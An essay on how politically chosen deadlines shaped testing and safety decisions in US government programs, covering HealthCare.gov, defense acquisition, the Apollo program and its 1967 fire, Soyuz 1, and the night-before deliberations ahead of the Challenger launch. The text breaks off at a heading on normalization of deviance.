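# Political deadlines in government technology programs, from Apollo to frontier AI

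## How political calendars set technical schedules

Two American astronauts landed on the Moon on July 20, 1969, five months before the end-of-decade deadline President John F. Kennedy had set eight years earlier. The US government opened HealthCare.gov, its website for buying health insurance, on October 1, 2013, the date the White House had promised. Only six people chose a plan through the site that day, according to the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, 2017).

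A political deadline is a completion date that someone chose for political reasons instead of deriving it from an estimate of the work. Governments have set them for spacecraft, missile defenses, nuclear reactors and websites. A speech or a statute usually shows where such a date came from. Showing that the deadline made the system less safe requires a record of someone dropping a test or overriding an objection to meet it, even when the suspicion is reasonable.

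### Where the dates come from

The loosest kind of political deadline is a goal that a leader announces, such as Kennedy's goal of a Moon landing. NASA's *July 20, 1969* describes it as a challenge that followed quickly on the first human spaceflights. No law requires the leader to meet an announced goal, and the leader can change the date with another speech. But doing so breaks a promise, which opponents will quote and which makes the next promise less believable. People further down the hierarchy have much less freedom, and they may not know what kind of deadline they are working to. HHS OIG found that some of the staff and contractors building HealthCare.gov wrongly believed that a statute fixed their launch date.

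A date set in law is hard to change. Only the legislature can amend a statute, and an agency must repeat the rulemaking process to amend a date in its own regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* distinguishes the nonbinding time frames Congress can set from hard statutory deadlines. Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) describes control over timing as one of the basic means by which Congress, the president and the courts control agencies.

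Statutory deadlines do not reliably make agencies act on time. *Compelling Compliance* (2024) cites data showing that federal agencies missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, over half of those in the dataset. It gives the example of the REAL ID Act of 2005, which required federal agencies to stop accepting identity cards that fell short of a new standard. Enforcement was postponed until May 7, 2025, 17 years after the first compliance deadline. An agency that misses a deadline risks a lawsuit. Courts rarely side with plaintiffs who allege unreasonable delay, but Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, notes an exception where a statute sets a specific deadline for a specific action. Most of this evidence concerns rules and other administrative decisions, so it is a poor guide to how often agencies miss deadlines for building machines.

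The US government wanted three new reactors running by July 4, 2026, the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence. Officials can't postpone an anniversary to give engineers more time, but they can stop tying the program to it. The program would then lose nearly all of its symbolic value, even though a reactor that started up on August 4 would still provide almost all of the planned electricity. An easier option is to redefine what has to happen by the anniversary.

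The end of a term is just as rigid, because a constitution fixes it and a first-term president can postpone it only by winning another election. If a project outlasts the term, the leader's successor may cancel it, redirect it or take the credit. This source of deadlines is also the hardest to document, because few leaders write down that they want something finished before they leave, and a target in the last year of a term may have been chosen for other reasons. The sources can overlap, too, as when a president announces a goal for an anniversary that falls within the term.

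### What happens when the work slips and the date does not

Schedule margin is the time between the planned finish of the work and the date the team has promised. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, recommends calculating it from risk. In GAO's *Schedule Contingency*, planners simulate the schedule with uncertain task lengths, then choose how confident they want to be of finishing on time. The margin is the time between the planned finish and the date that gives that level of confidence.

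A hypothetical agency plans a new payment system with 6 months of design, 12 of building and 6 of testing, or 24 months in all. In a simulation of this schedule, 80 percent of the runs finish by month 28, so the agency promises month 28 and holds 4 months of margin. That still leaves a one-in-five chance of finishing late, and a promise at the 55 or 65 percent level would be even riskier, because programs tend to finish late more than they finish early. Under a political deadline, the date is set first and the margin is whatever time is left after the planned work.

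Now suppose that design runs 2 months late and building runs another 4 months late. The programmers finish at month 24 instead of month 18. Even with the 4-month margin used up, 6 months of testing would end at month 30, 2 months after the promised date. Schedulers call this shortfall negative float, which GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) defines as the time a program must recover to avoid overrunning a fixed date. The agency would announce month 30 as the new date if it could. Otherwise, it has four ways to recover the 2 months.

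| Way to recover 2 months | In the example | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Add people | Bring in more testers and programmers | Higher cost, and lower quality if the newcomers have less experience |
| Cut scope (what the program must deliver) | Open without online appeals | Users lose a function, and some functions are the reason for the project |
| Run tasks in parallel | Test the parts and the whole system at the same time | Overloaded staff, and tests of parts that later change |
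| Cut testing | Do 4 months of tests instead of 6 | Faults stay in the system and nobody knows about them |

The first three techniques and most of their side effects come from GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration*. Cutting tests is not on GAO's list, but it is common, and the example shows why. By month 24 the design and building are over, so testing is the only large block of time left to shorten. New people would need weeks to learn the system, and dropping a function that the programmers have already built would save only the time needed to test it. A missing function is also obvious on opening day, while 2 months of skipped tests are not. An agency that skips a test also avoids the time needed to repair any faults it would have found.

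*Effectiveness of DOD Development Test and Evaluation*, an older review of six US weapons programs that had run late and over cost, found that in five of them the agencies had reduced or skipped tests meant to resolve technical uncertainties. The agencies had not formally assessed the risk of doing so.

The Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, designed to fly at five times the speed of sound or more, is a current example. DefenseScoop (2025), a defense news site, reported GAO's finding that delays would cut the missile's flight tests from seven to five. The deadline comes from the missile's procurement track, which, DefenseScoop later explained, requires a program to build prototypes and begin fielding within five years. Program officials replied that five flights would still give them enough confidence to declare the missile operational. They may be right, since running fewer tests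 doesn't necessarily mean the missile is worse. But by July 2026, officials were telling GAO that the schedule had "effectively zero margin" left, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026). One serious test failure would probably keep the program from finishing even the five flights. The program no longer has time to respond to test results, which seems a bigger loss than the two flights.

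Some programs build or field a system while they are still developing and testing it, which engineers call concurrency. The Air Force plans to start producing new engines for its B-52 bombers before critical flight testing, and GAO warns in *B-52 Bomber* (2026) that this raises the risk that the aircraft will not work as intended. Any fault the tests reveal will already be in the engines made by then.

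Programs do not always meet fixed dates. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found several major programs postponing intermediate milestones while leaving their delivery dates unchanged, which GAO took as a sign that the dates were unrealistic. The average time to deliver a first capability had grown to more than 12 years. In defense, an impossible schedule usually leads to a late system, and the risk that testing will be cut arises mainly where someone insists on the date.

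Some deadlines in space exploration are not political. A spacecraft can leave for Mars only during a window of about a month that recurs roughly every 26 months. After losing two Mars spacecraft in 1999, NASA commissioned a review, published as the *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000). The report argued that the missions' launch date, rocket (and therefore weight), scientific instruments and budget were all fixed. Only margins and risk could vary, and risk grew where margins were thin.

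During a full-system test, the lander's touchdown sensors were miswired because of a design error, and the team did not repeat the test with the correct wiring. Most likely, the jolt of the legs unfolding above Mars then produced a false touchdown signal, and the software shut off the engines in mid-descent. The reviewers blamed tight funding as well as the tight schedule. The orbiter and lander together cost about as much as the successful Mars Pathfinder mission but carried about three times as much science, and the reviewers estimated that they were underfunded by at least 30 percent. Because funding also played a part, the losses are weak evidence about the effect of deadlines alone.

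Deep Space 1, a technology mission of the same period, is a better test of the point. It also had thin margins but did not depend on a planetary launch window. Its managers delayed the launch by several months and reduced the requirements, and the mission succeeded. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000), the fuller version of the review, attributes much of that success to the freedom to make these changes and to help from experienced senior managers.

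### Why a leader may prefer the earlier date

A president with two years left in office gets the credit for what works within those two years. If the engineers ask for three, a successor will open the project. The president may therefore lose nearly all of the project's political benefit by waiting another year for a safer system, even though the delay may do the public little harm.

Fear of a visible failure gives leaders a reason to delay, which can outweigh their wish for a success in office. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a success in office is worth 10 points to a leader, a public failure is worth −30, and the system has a 30 percent chance of failing if it opens now. Opening now is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average. Leaving it to a successor is worth 0, so the leader waits.

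If the leader has also publicly promised to open on schedule, and breaking that promise subtracts 5 points, then waiting is worth −5 to the leader and opening is still worth −2. The leader therefore opens, although the engineering hasn't changed. But if six more months of testing would reduce the chance of failure to 5 percent, waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8 to the public, assuming it values success and failure as the leader does, because the public will still be there in six months.

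Breaking a promise to meet a deadline can do much more than embarrass a leader. HHS OIG reported that some officials feared a late HealthCare.gov would help efforts in Congress to repeal the health insurance law. Fear of failure also protects the public only against failures that appear quickly. A website that crashes on its first morning hurts the people in office, but a flaw in a missile interceptor may stay hidden until a war long after they have left, in which case the risk of failure doesn't enter the leader's calculation. This argument describes incentives and does not show that any particular leader acted on them. Statistical studies of spending around elections test part of it.

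### The go/no-go decision

Pressure to meet a political deadline affects engineering at the go/no-go decision, the formal decision whether to launch, release or switch on a system. The politician who set the date usually does not make this decision. In spaceflight, senior agency managers decide after hearing from their engineers. For a federal computer system, a senior official signs an "authorization to operate" and so accepts responsibility for the risk. Military leaders decide when to field a weapon; the Air Force expects to have results from at least the first three flights of its hypersonic missile before it decides. Medicines and civil aircraft need approval from an outside regulator. The official responsible for a decision may grant a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed although the system has not met some safety or test requirement.

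Authority to certify a system can also move to another agency during a program. The Air Force is buying two new presidential aircraft and revising their test plan so that it can take over airworthiness certification from the Federal Aviation Administration, Breaking Defense reported. The change would make the Air Force both the buyer and the certifier of the aircraft. Officials said it would give them more flexibility in dealing with technical problems, and they named the compressed time for testing as the program's biggest risk.

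Decision-makers need to hear bad news, but in NASA's Mars program it did not reach headquarters. When headquarters sent its objectives and constraints to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA center that ran the missions, managers there treated them as orders. They responded with a positive picture instead of a frank account of the risks, and headquarters took this for agreement. The reviewers recommended that senior managers state one rule unambiguously: "If not ready—do not launch." They acknowledged that missing a Mars window was serious, since the next one was about 26 months away, but judged that launching unprepared was worse.

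The delay after a missed political date can be much shorter. The website for Medicare's prescription drug program opened three weeks late, after the agency that later built HealthCare.gov postponed it on the planned opening day and again on two later promised dates.

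## Apollo and the end-of-decade goal

President Kennedy nearly gave NASA a deadline of 1967 for landing on the Moon, two years earlier than the one it met. In April 1961, days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth, Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space program that the United States could win. NASA was then planning a landing for 1970. It told Johnson that a determined national effort might bring the landing forward to 1967, at an extra cost of $11.4 billion, according to the political scientist John Logsdon's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* (1970).

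The first draft of Kennedy's speech to Congress apparently set 1967 as the goal for a Moon landing. NASA's first human spaceflight program, Project Mercury, was already running late, and the agency suggested promising a landing by the end of the decade instead. The White House agreed. American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position* credits the advice to James Webb, NASA's administrator, who wanted two more years to solve any problems that arose. The change lengthened a schedule of about six and a half years by roughly 30 percent. That margin was a guess, since Americans had spent only 15 minutes in space when Kennedy spoke.

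Politics may also have influenced the choice of the earlier date. American Spacecraft cites a 1994 interview with Robert Seamans, then NASA's third-ranking official, as evidence that 1967 appealed to US leaders because it was the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution, which they expected the Soviets to mark with something spectacular in space. An interview given 33 years later is thin evidence, and NASA's planners also had technical studies to support their estimate.

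### The White House recordings

Kennedy had publicly promised a moon landing by the end of the decade, but in November 1962 NASA's managers were aiming for late 1967 or early 1968. Brainerd Holmes, who ran the human spaceflight program, wanted more than $400 million in extra funds that year to keep to that schedule. NASA Administrator James Webb had refused to request the money, and Holmes had complained to the press and to Kennedy.

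Kennedy recorded the meeting he called to settle the matter. In the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Holmes estimates that the money would move the first landing from October 1967 to May 1967. Webb doubted that it would save much time. He thought a crash program would keep managers busy with one crisis after another, and that contractors would use it to run up costs. One contractor wanted to spend $25 million a month on the two-person Gemini spacecraft, and Webb was allowing $16 million.

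Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, told Kennedy that NASA had scheduled Mercury for 18 to 24 months but had taken 39. He therefore opposed any public commitment to 1967, though he wanted a tight internal schedule to keep the pressure on. With an early internal date and a later public one, NASA could miss the first without breaking the president's promise.

Kennedy cared more about when the Soviets might land, which nobody in the room knew. He said that finishing six months behind them would be very serious and that other space projects could wait. Webb would not call the landing NASA's top priority, partly because engineers needed scientific data to design the spacecraft. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, warned that they were guessing about the Moon's surface and could cause a disaster. Kennedy told Webb, "I'm not that interested in space." He accepted research that the landing needed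 but wouldn't spend billions on the rest.

Kennedy left the $400 million undecided that morning, but this probably made little difference. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* concludes that the landing date ultimately depended on the lunar module, which would carry two astronauts down to the surface. Its designers had technical problems that money could not solve, and no module capable of landing was available until the summer of 1969.

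When Kennedy and Webb met again on September 18, 1963, Congress was cutting NASA's budget, and Kennedy expected to have no spectacular flight to show for the money in the 14 months before the 1964 election. "So I'm going into the campaign to defend this program," he said on a tape that the JFK Library (2011) later released. He wanted a military justification for Apollo because it looked like an expensive stunt without one. Webb warned that the proposed cut would delay the program by at least a year. If Congress cut the budget in both 1964 and 1965, he said, NASA would have little more than a fighting chance of landing on the Moon within the decade.

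Kennedy then asked whether the landing would happen during his presidency if he won a second term. Webb said it would not, though astronauts would probably fly past the Moon. A second term would have ended on January 20, 1969, six months before the actual landing. A 1967 landing would have fallen within that term, but Kennedy had accepted NASA's advice in 1961 and moved his deadline beyond his last possible day in office. A wish to finish before leaving office, the usual worry about political deadlines, therefore can't explain the date. The election mattered to the budget because Kennedy would have to ask voters in 1964 to keep paying for a landing that would happen under his successor.

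Kennedy was also looking for a way out of the race. Two days after the meeting, he spoke at the United Nations and proposed a joint expedition with the Soviets. Garber's *Multiple Means to an End* shows that he had been sounding them out about cooperation since May 1961, while he was approving the competitive program. His assassination in November 1963 ended that effort, turned Apollo into a memorial to him, and removed the person who could most easily have changed the date.

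### Testing the whole rocket at once

NASA had already used up its two years of margin by then. George Mueller, who replaced Holmes in 1963, found that at the current pace the first landing might not come until 1971. His review put the odds of landing by the end of the decade at about 1 in 10, according to Invention & Technology's *Fire In The Cockpit!*

Mueller recovered the time by changing how NASA tested its rockets. Engineers usually tested a large rocket in steps, flying the first stage under dummy upper stages and then replacing the dummies with working stages on later flights. Mueller decided to launch the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, with three working stages and a spacecraft on its first flight, an approach called all-up testing. He also cut the planned uncrewed Saturn V flights from six to three and dropped the crewed flights of the smaller Saturn I.

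The engineering case for all-up testing is that each launch can test more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three stages has a 90 percent chance of working. If NASA added one stage at a time, it would need at least three launches to fly the whole rocket. An all-up launch would have a 73 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of testing everything on the first flight. If only the third stage failed, engineers would still learn how the other two performed. They would also see how the real stages affect one another, which dummy stages can hide.

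If the first stage fails early in an all-up test, the upper stages are destroyed before they can be tried, so engineers have to test each stage thoroughly on the ground first. Fewer flights also mean fewer chances to catch an intermittent fault. The first Saturn V flew in November 1967, and all three stages worked. Mueller had adopted all-up testing to meet the end-of-decade deadline, but the method was defensible even without a deadline.

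### The Phillips review and the Apollo 1 fire

NASA's dealings with its main spacecraft contractor are better evidence that the schedule cut into testing. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the Apollo program director, led a NASA team that examined North American Aviation, which built the crew's command module and the Saturn V's second stage. The second stage kept falling behind even though hardware and tests had already been dropped from the plan. The company had rescheduled one major firing test five times, for a total delay of more than a year. For the spacecraft, the team found that "delayed and compromised" test programs might leave NASA without fully qualified vehicles for the lunar landing.

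Mueller sent the company a list of the concessions NASA had made to it. NASA had left several subsystems out of one spacecraft and cut seven mock-ups and flight spacecraft, partly to relieve the schedule and partly to limit costs. The reviewers blamed the delays on poor management and workmanship, and thought the company could do the job better with fewer people. A later date would have allowed more testing but would not necessarily have fixed those problems.

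On January 27, 1967, the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad, less than a month before their planned flight. Pure oxygen filled the cabin at slightly above atmospheric pressure. A fire started, probably from an electrical arc, and spread quickly through combustible materials. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inward, the rising pressure held it shut. All three men died from inhaling toxic gases.

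The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, from NASA's own inquiry, describes several signs of hurried work. NASA issued 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure at 5:30 p.m. the day before the test, and four more pages that morning. When the company delivered the spacecraft, 113 significant engineering orders were still outstanding. Officials agreed orally to start the test without completing and signing the required list of preconditions. The board concluded that the late revisions kept the test staff from learning the procedure properly but did not contribute to the accident.

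The central finding about the Apollo 204 fire was that nobody had classified the test as hazardous, so no fire or medical teams were standing by. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) attributes that failure to complacency. NASA had used pure oxygen safely throughout Mercury and Gemini, and its officials believed they had eliminated every source of ignition. The slow hatch didn't result from haste either. NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch and rejected it because it might open by accident in space.

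Webb gave the most direct evidence that the schedule had affected safety. He told senators in November 1967 that the redesigned cabin drew partly on knowledge NASA had at the time of the fire but could not have used "without major change in the whole schedule." He cited the removal of combustible material as an example of an improvement, but did not make clear whether NASA had known before the fire how much it needed to do this. His testimony does not establish that any of the improvements NASA already knew about would have saved the crew.

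In the hearings published as *Apollo Accident*, Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, said he had never seen NASA knowingly sacrifice crew safety to an operational requirement. His statement seems to differ from Webb's, but both can be true if the people in charge did not see how dangerous the cabin was. A less crowded schedule might have given someone time to notice, but the investigators did not show that it would have.

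The fire also revealed how little bad news had reached the people responsible for oversight. Webb apparently did not know the Phillips report existed, according to a NASA history page, and the Senate committee first obtained a copy from an unofficial source. Committee members Edward Brooke and Charles Percy pointed out that the spacecraft that burned had been on the production line during Phillips's inspection, but they declined to conclude that the faults he found had caused the fire.

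### The redesign and the pause

NASA stopped crewed flights for 21 months after the Apollo 1 fire. It gave the command module a quick-opening hatch, restricted combustible materials and modified the cabin so that it could use air on the launch pad. It also set up a flight safety office independent of the program managers, and Congress created an outside safety panel.

Managers first expected to resume crewed flights around March 1968, then moved the date to May and later to the summer as the redesign grew. Astronauts first flew the new spacecraft in October, on Apollo 7. A smaller redesign would have made the 1969 deadline easier to meet, so these delays count against the claim that the deadline overrode everything else.

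The margin changed greatly over the program:

| Date of estimate | Expected first landing | Margin before the end of 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | Late 1967 or early 1968 | About 2 years |
| September 1963, before all-up testing | Perhaps 1971 | At least 1 year too late |
| After Mueller's changes, before the fire | Late 1968 | About 1 year |
| January 1968, after the fire | Possibly by the end of 1969 | Little or none |
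| Actual landing | July 20, 1969 | 5 months |

The pause may have delayed the landing less than it appears, since the lunar module was late anyway, but NASA could not have known that it would still meet the deadline. The Senate committee thought the accident might well push the landing into the 1970s. It wanted safety to come before target dates, but it also called the date essential to managing the program, because the work would otherwise take ever more time and money. Brooke and Percy went further, writing that a delay into the next decade would be neither a political nor a technical disaster and that "the goal is more incentive than directive."

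### Soyuz 1

On April 23, 1967, three months after the Apollo fire, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, a type of spacecraft that had not yet completed a successful test flight. He was supposed to meet a second crewed craft due to launch the next day. One of his solar panels failed to open, which left him short of power, and he had trouble controlling the craft's orientation. Controllers canceled the second launch and brought him back. His main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve did not open properly, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

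All three earlier attempts to fly an uncrewed Soyuz had gone badly. Controllers lost proper control of the first craft and destroyed it. The second never left the ground because its escape rocket ignited on the pad and started a fire. The third returned with a hole burned through its heat shield and sank in the Aral Sea. Soviet managers tried to correct these faults but launched Komarov without first completing a trouble-free test flight.

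Their reasons are less certain. Soviet leaders are often said to have demanded a space spectacular for May Day, which was a week away, or for the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution in November. In the most dramatic version, engineers had listed 203 defects and Gagarin tried to get a warning to the leadership. That version relies heavily on what a former KGB officer recalled decades later. Some political pressure is plausible, but the race with Apollo was a reason to hurry even without an anniversary. One more test might not have saved Komarov either, because the parachute had opened on the previous flight.

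### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

In 1968 NASA also had to decide whether to put people on a rocket that had recently malfunctioned. On the second Saturn V flight, in April, the rocket shook violently as it climbed, two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart in orbit. Engineers traced the faults and tested their repairs on the ground. NASA's November 1967 schedule called for a third Saturn V flight without a crew, followed by a crewed flight in Earth orbit with the lunar module.

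The lunar module was not ready, so in August George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft program, proposed sending the command module around the Moon without it in December. Waiting for the lunar module would lose months that NASA needed to meet the deadline, and flying the command module alone in Earth orbit would mostly repeat Apollo 7. A lunar flight would test navigation, communications and temperature control at the distance where later crews would need them. American officials also suspected that the Soviets were about to send cosmonauts around the Moon.

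NASA committed to the lunar flight in November 1968, after Apollo 7 had succeeded. Borman and two other astronauts launched on December 21, on the rocket originally meant for the third uncrewed test, and circled the Moon ten times. The flight fulfilled Webb's prediction to Kennedy four weeks before a second Kennedy term would have ended.

The decision to send Apollo 8 into lunar orbit had good technical grounds, and NASA had done more than the Soviets to understand its earlier failures. But the flight was still very risky because the crew depended on a single main engine to leave lunar orbit and had no lunar module to fall back on. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the astronauts survived by using their lunar module as a lifeboat. The same explosion on Apollo 8 would almost certainly have killed the crew. NASA might have accepted that risk just to beat the Soviets, even without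 the 1969 deadline, so the flight doesn't clearly show the deadline's effect.

### What the date left behind

Logsdon came to think that the deadline had done more harm to the later space program than to Apollo itself. In *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today* (2011), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that NASA had to choose the design most likely to reach the Moon in time. It built the enormous Saturn V and a lander suited only to the Moon. Neither fitted any later program that politicians were willing to fund. The White House canceled the last three planned landings, and President Richard Nixon cut NASA's share of the federal budget to a quarter of its peak. After December 1972, nobody left Earth orbit for decades.

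The effect of the deadline is hard to separate from that of the race. Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviets, and the main reason for paying for Moon flights disappeared once the United States had done so. More adaptable hardware might have survived Nixon's cuts, but a slower program might also have lost its funding before it reached the Moon. Kennedy was already struggling to defend the budget in 1963, and the options his administration reviewed that autumn included canceling Apollo.

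## Schedule pressure before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard, including Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher from New Hampshire. President Ronald Reagan was due to give the State of the Union address that evening, and a story soon spread that the White House had wanted the shuttle in orbit before the speech. People still repeat it. American Heritage's *Did The White House Trigger The Challenger Catastrophe?* (2024) describes the launch as "quite possibly" a planned backdrop for the speech. It cites as evidence that nobody has disclosed what messages the White House may have sent to NASA, but this lack of disclosure doesn't show that the White House pushed for a launch.

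### The State of the Union story

One fact does support the story. Weeks before the launch, the office of William Graham, NASA's acting administrator, sent the White House suggested text for the speech. Reagan would have told the country that, as he spoke, McAuliffe was taking everyone on "the ultimate field trip." The White House's *News Summary* (1986), a digest of press coverage for its staff, includes ABC's report on the draft. ABC noted that the White House routinely requested such text from every agency, but also raised the possibility that NASA officials had tried to time the launch to the speech. The draft shows that Graham's office expected Challenger to be in orbit by the evening of the speech, but not that anyone insisted on launching by then.

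Reagan denied that the White House had ever pressed NASA to meet a launch schedule. Jesse Moore, who gave the final order to launch Challenger, said there had been "absolutely no pressure," according to Education Week (1986). Some members of Congress suspected pressure from the companies whose satellites the shuttle carried. Two hours after the accident, a reporter at a White House briefing had already asked whether 15 launches in one year was too ambitious (*Press Briefing by Larry Speakes*, 1986).

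The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, investigated the rumor of outside pressure to launch. It questioned everyone who had played a key role in the launch decision, and all of them swore that there had been no outside intervention or pressure. Many people with smaller roles gave sworn statements that they knew of none.

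In one version of the rumor, NASA had planned a live link with the crew during the speech. Investigators interviewed everyone who would have had to arrange it, and all denied that such a plan existed. NASA also didn't schedule such broadcasts in the first 48 hours of a flight, because crews needed time to adjust. The commission concluded that NASA officials alone had made the decision to launch, "without any outside intervention or pressure."

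The sworn statements are strong evidence against an order or a phone call from the White House, since many people would have had to lie. The evidence against the live link is even stronger because it includes a scheduling rule as well as people's memories. But an official who knew about the speech, and knew that the administrator's office wanted the mention, could have felt some pressure without receiving a message from anyone. Sworn testimony can't exclude that, partly because the official might not have noticed it. The commission's conclusion also covers only pressure from outside NASA, so it is compatible with a wish within NASA to please the president and with any amount of pressure from NASA's own schedule.

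### Twenty-four flights a year

NASA had promoted the shuttle as a way to make spaceflight "routine and economical," and the savings depended on flying often. On July 4, 1982, the day the test flights ended, Reagan made the shuttle the government's main launch vehicle and told NASA to make it fully operational and cost-effective. One early plan called for a flight every week. By 1985 NASA had reduced the goal to 24 flights a year by 1990, but it flew only nine in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986. The Rogers Commission found that nine had already strained the system and that NASA probably could not have flown 15. The individual launch dates followed from a promise to politicians and customers rather than from what NASA's workforce could do, although they were not political deadlines in the way that Kennedy's was.

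Astronaut training suffered most because it came last. Planners chose the cargo, engineers used that choice to design the flight and prepare its software, and the crew trained on the result. Any delay or late change left less time for training. NASA's two simulators could prepare crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the commission that later in 1986 somebody would have had to "stand up and say we have got to slip the launch."

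NASA was also short of spare parts because it had cut $83 million from the $285 million its managers said they needed for orbiter supplies. Technicians therefore took parts from one orbiter to use in another. Challenger needed about 300 parts before its last flight, and 45 of them, including a fuel cell, came from other orbiters. Each transfer required extra work inside two spacecraft, which created more chances to damage something. Some contract employees at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida were working 72 hours a week or more. Fatigue contributed to a serious incident on January 6, 1986, when the shuttle Columbia lost liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned launch.

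Politicians interfered with the preparations more directly by joining the crews. At a late stage, NASA added Senator Jake Garn to a 1985 flight and Representative Bill Nelson to Columbia's January 1986 flight. Nelson took the seat of Gregory Jarvis, an engineer at the satellite maker Hughes. NASA moved Jarvis to Challenger three months before its launch, and he died in the accident.

Leonard Nicholson, a shuttle manager at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, said that his staff had complained about late changes but that "the political aspects of the decision are so overwhelming" that the complaints carried little weight. His testimony is good evidence that politics influenced the program, but the evidence that this caused harm is weaker. The changes distracted people who had more important work, but the commission did not link them to the fault that destroyed Challenger. Customers and faulty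 hardware also caused more of the major changes in 1985 than politicians did.

The fast pace also left little time to learn from each flight. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review on January 15, while Columbia was still in orbit. Inspectors later found that hot gas had eroded a seal in one of Columbia's booster joints, the type of joint that would fail on Challenger. Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, had this information the day before Challenger's launch, too late for the formal review. Columbia had also come back with badly damaged brakes. The manager responsible for the brakes heard about the damage the day before Challenger's launch but did not learn how bad it was until two days after the launch.

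The commission's clearest example of a date overriding a safety improvement was a plan, never carried out, to launch two planetary probes on separate shuttle missions in May 1986. Each probe was attached to a Centaur booster filled with highly volatile propellant. The launch period was set by the positions of the planets, not by politics, and missing it would have meant waiting a year. NASA had already granted several safety waivers, and in its rush it left out improvements planned for a later military version of the booster. After the accident, it set aside more than $75 million for safety and operational improvements to the first two Centaurs.

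### The night before the launch

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. Since 1982 NASA had classed these seals as parts that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if they failed. After a flight in 1985 returned with badly eroded seals, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, which bars flights until someone resolves the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The two most senior shuttle managers, Moore and Arnold Aldrich, knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

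On January 27 high winds forced NASA to postpone Challenger's launch by a day, and forecasters expected the temperature to fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight. The Rogers Commission reconstructed what followed almost hour by hour:

- **2:30 p.m., Eastern time.** Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, called a meeting of engineers. They were worried because the forecast was far below any temperature for which they had data.
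- **5:45 p.m.** In a first conference call, Thiokol proposed waiting until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood this as a recommendation to delay and suggested telling Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program from Houston. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought that Thiokol was only raising questions, and he did not tell Aldrich.
- **8:45 p.m.** In a second call, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that cold rubber hardens and seals more slowly. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest launch so far, with the seals at 53°F, more soot had blown past the first seal than on any other flight. Somebody replied that soot had also appeared on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.
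- **Before 10:30 p.m.** George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights. He later agreed that he might have said that such a rule could keep NASA from launching until April.
- **10:30 p.m.** Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that they were getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without polling the engineers.
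- **11 p.m.** Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke up.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay after the call, and NASA officials told him the decision was not his concern. Mulloy and Reinartz then phoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters but did not mention the O-rings. The next morning an inspection team measured about 8°F on part of the right booster, which later failed. The team did not report the reading because no launch rule covered surface temperatures.

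The Rogers Commission noticed that witness after witness never mentioned NASA's safety staff. It discovered that nobody had invited a safety representative to the conference call and that none sat on the team that managed the countdown. Marshall's safety office reported to the director responsible for developing the hardware the office was supposed to check. The office had also lost staff while the number of flights rose.

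Lund told the commission that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready, but that night its managers came to believe they had to prove the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The commission disagreed, concluding that Thiokol had changed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Forty years later, the Daily Herald reported a similar recollection from Brian Russell, another engineer who was in the room.

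This sequence is hard to reconcile with the State of the Union story. Thiokol first asked for a delay of a few hours, and an afternoon launch would still have put McAuliffe in orbit before an evening speech. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection, so they could not have overruled it to please the president. Mulloy was worried about having to wait until April, because a rule against launching below 53°F would have prevented NASA from launching on many winter mornings in a year when it had already scheduled more flights than it could manage.

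### Normalization of deviance

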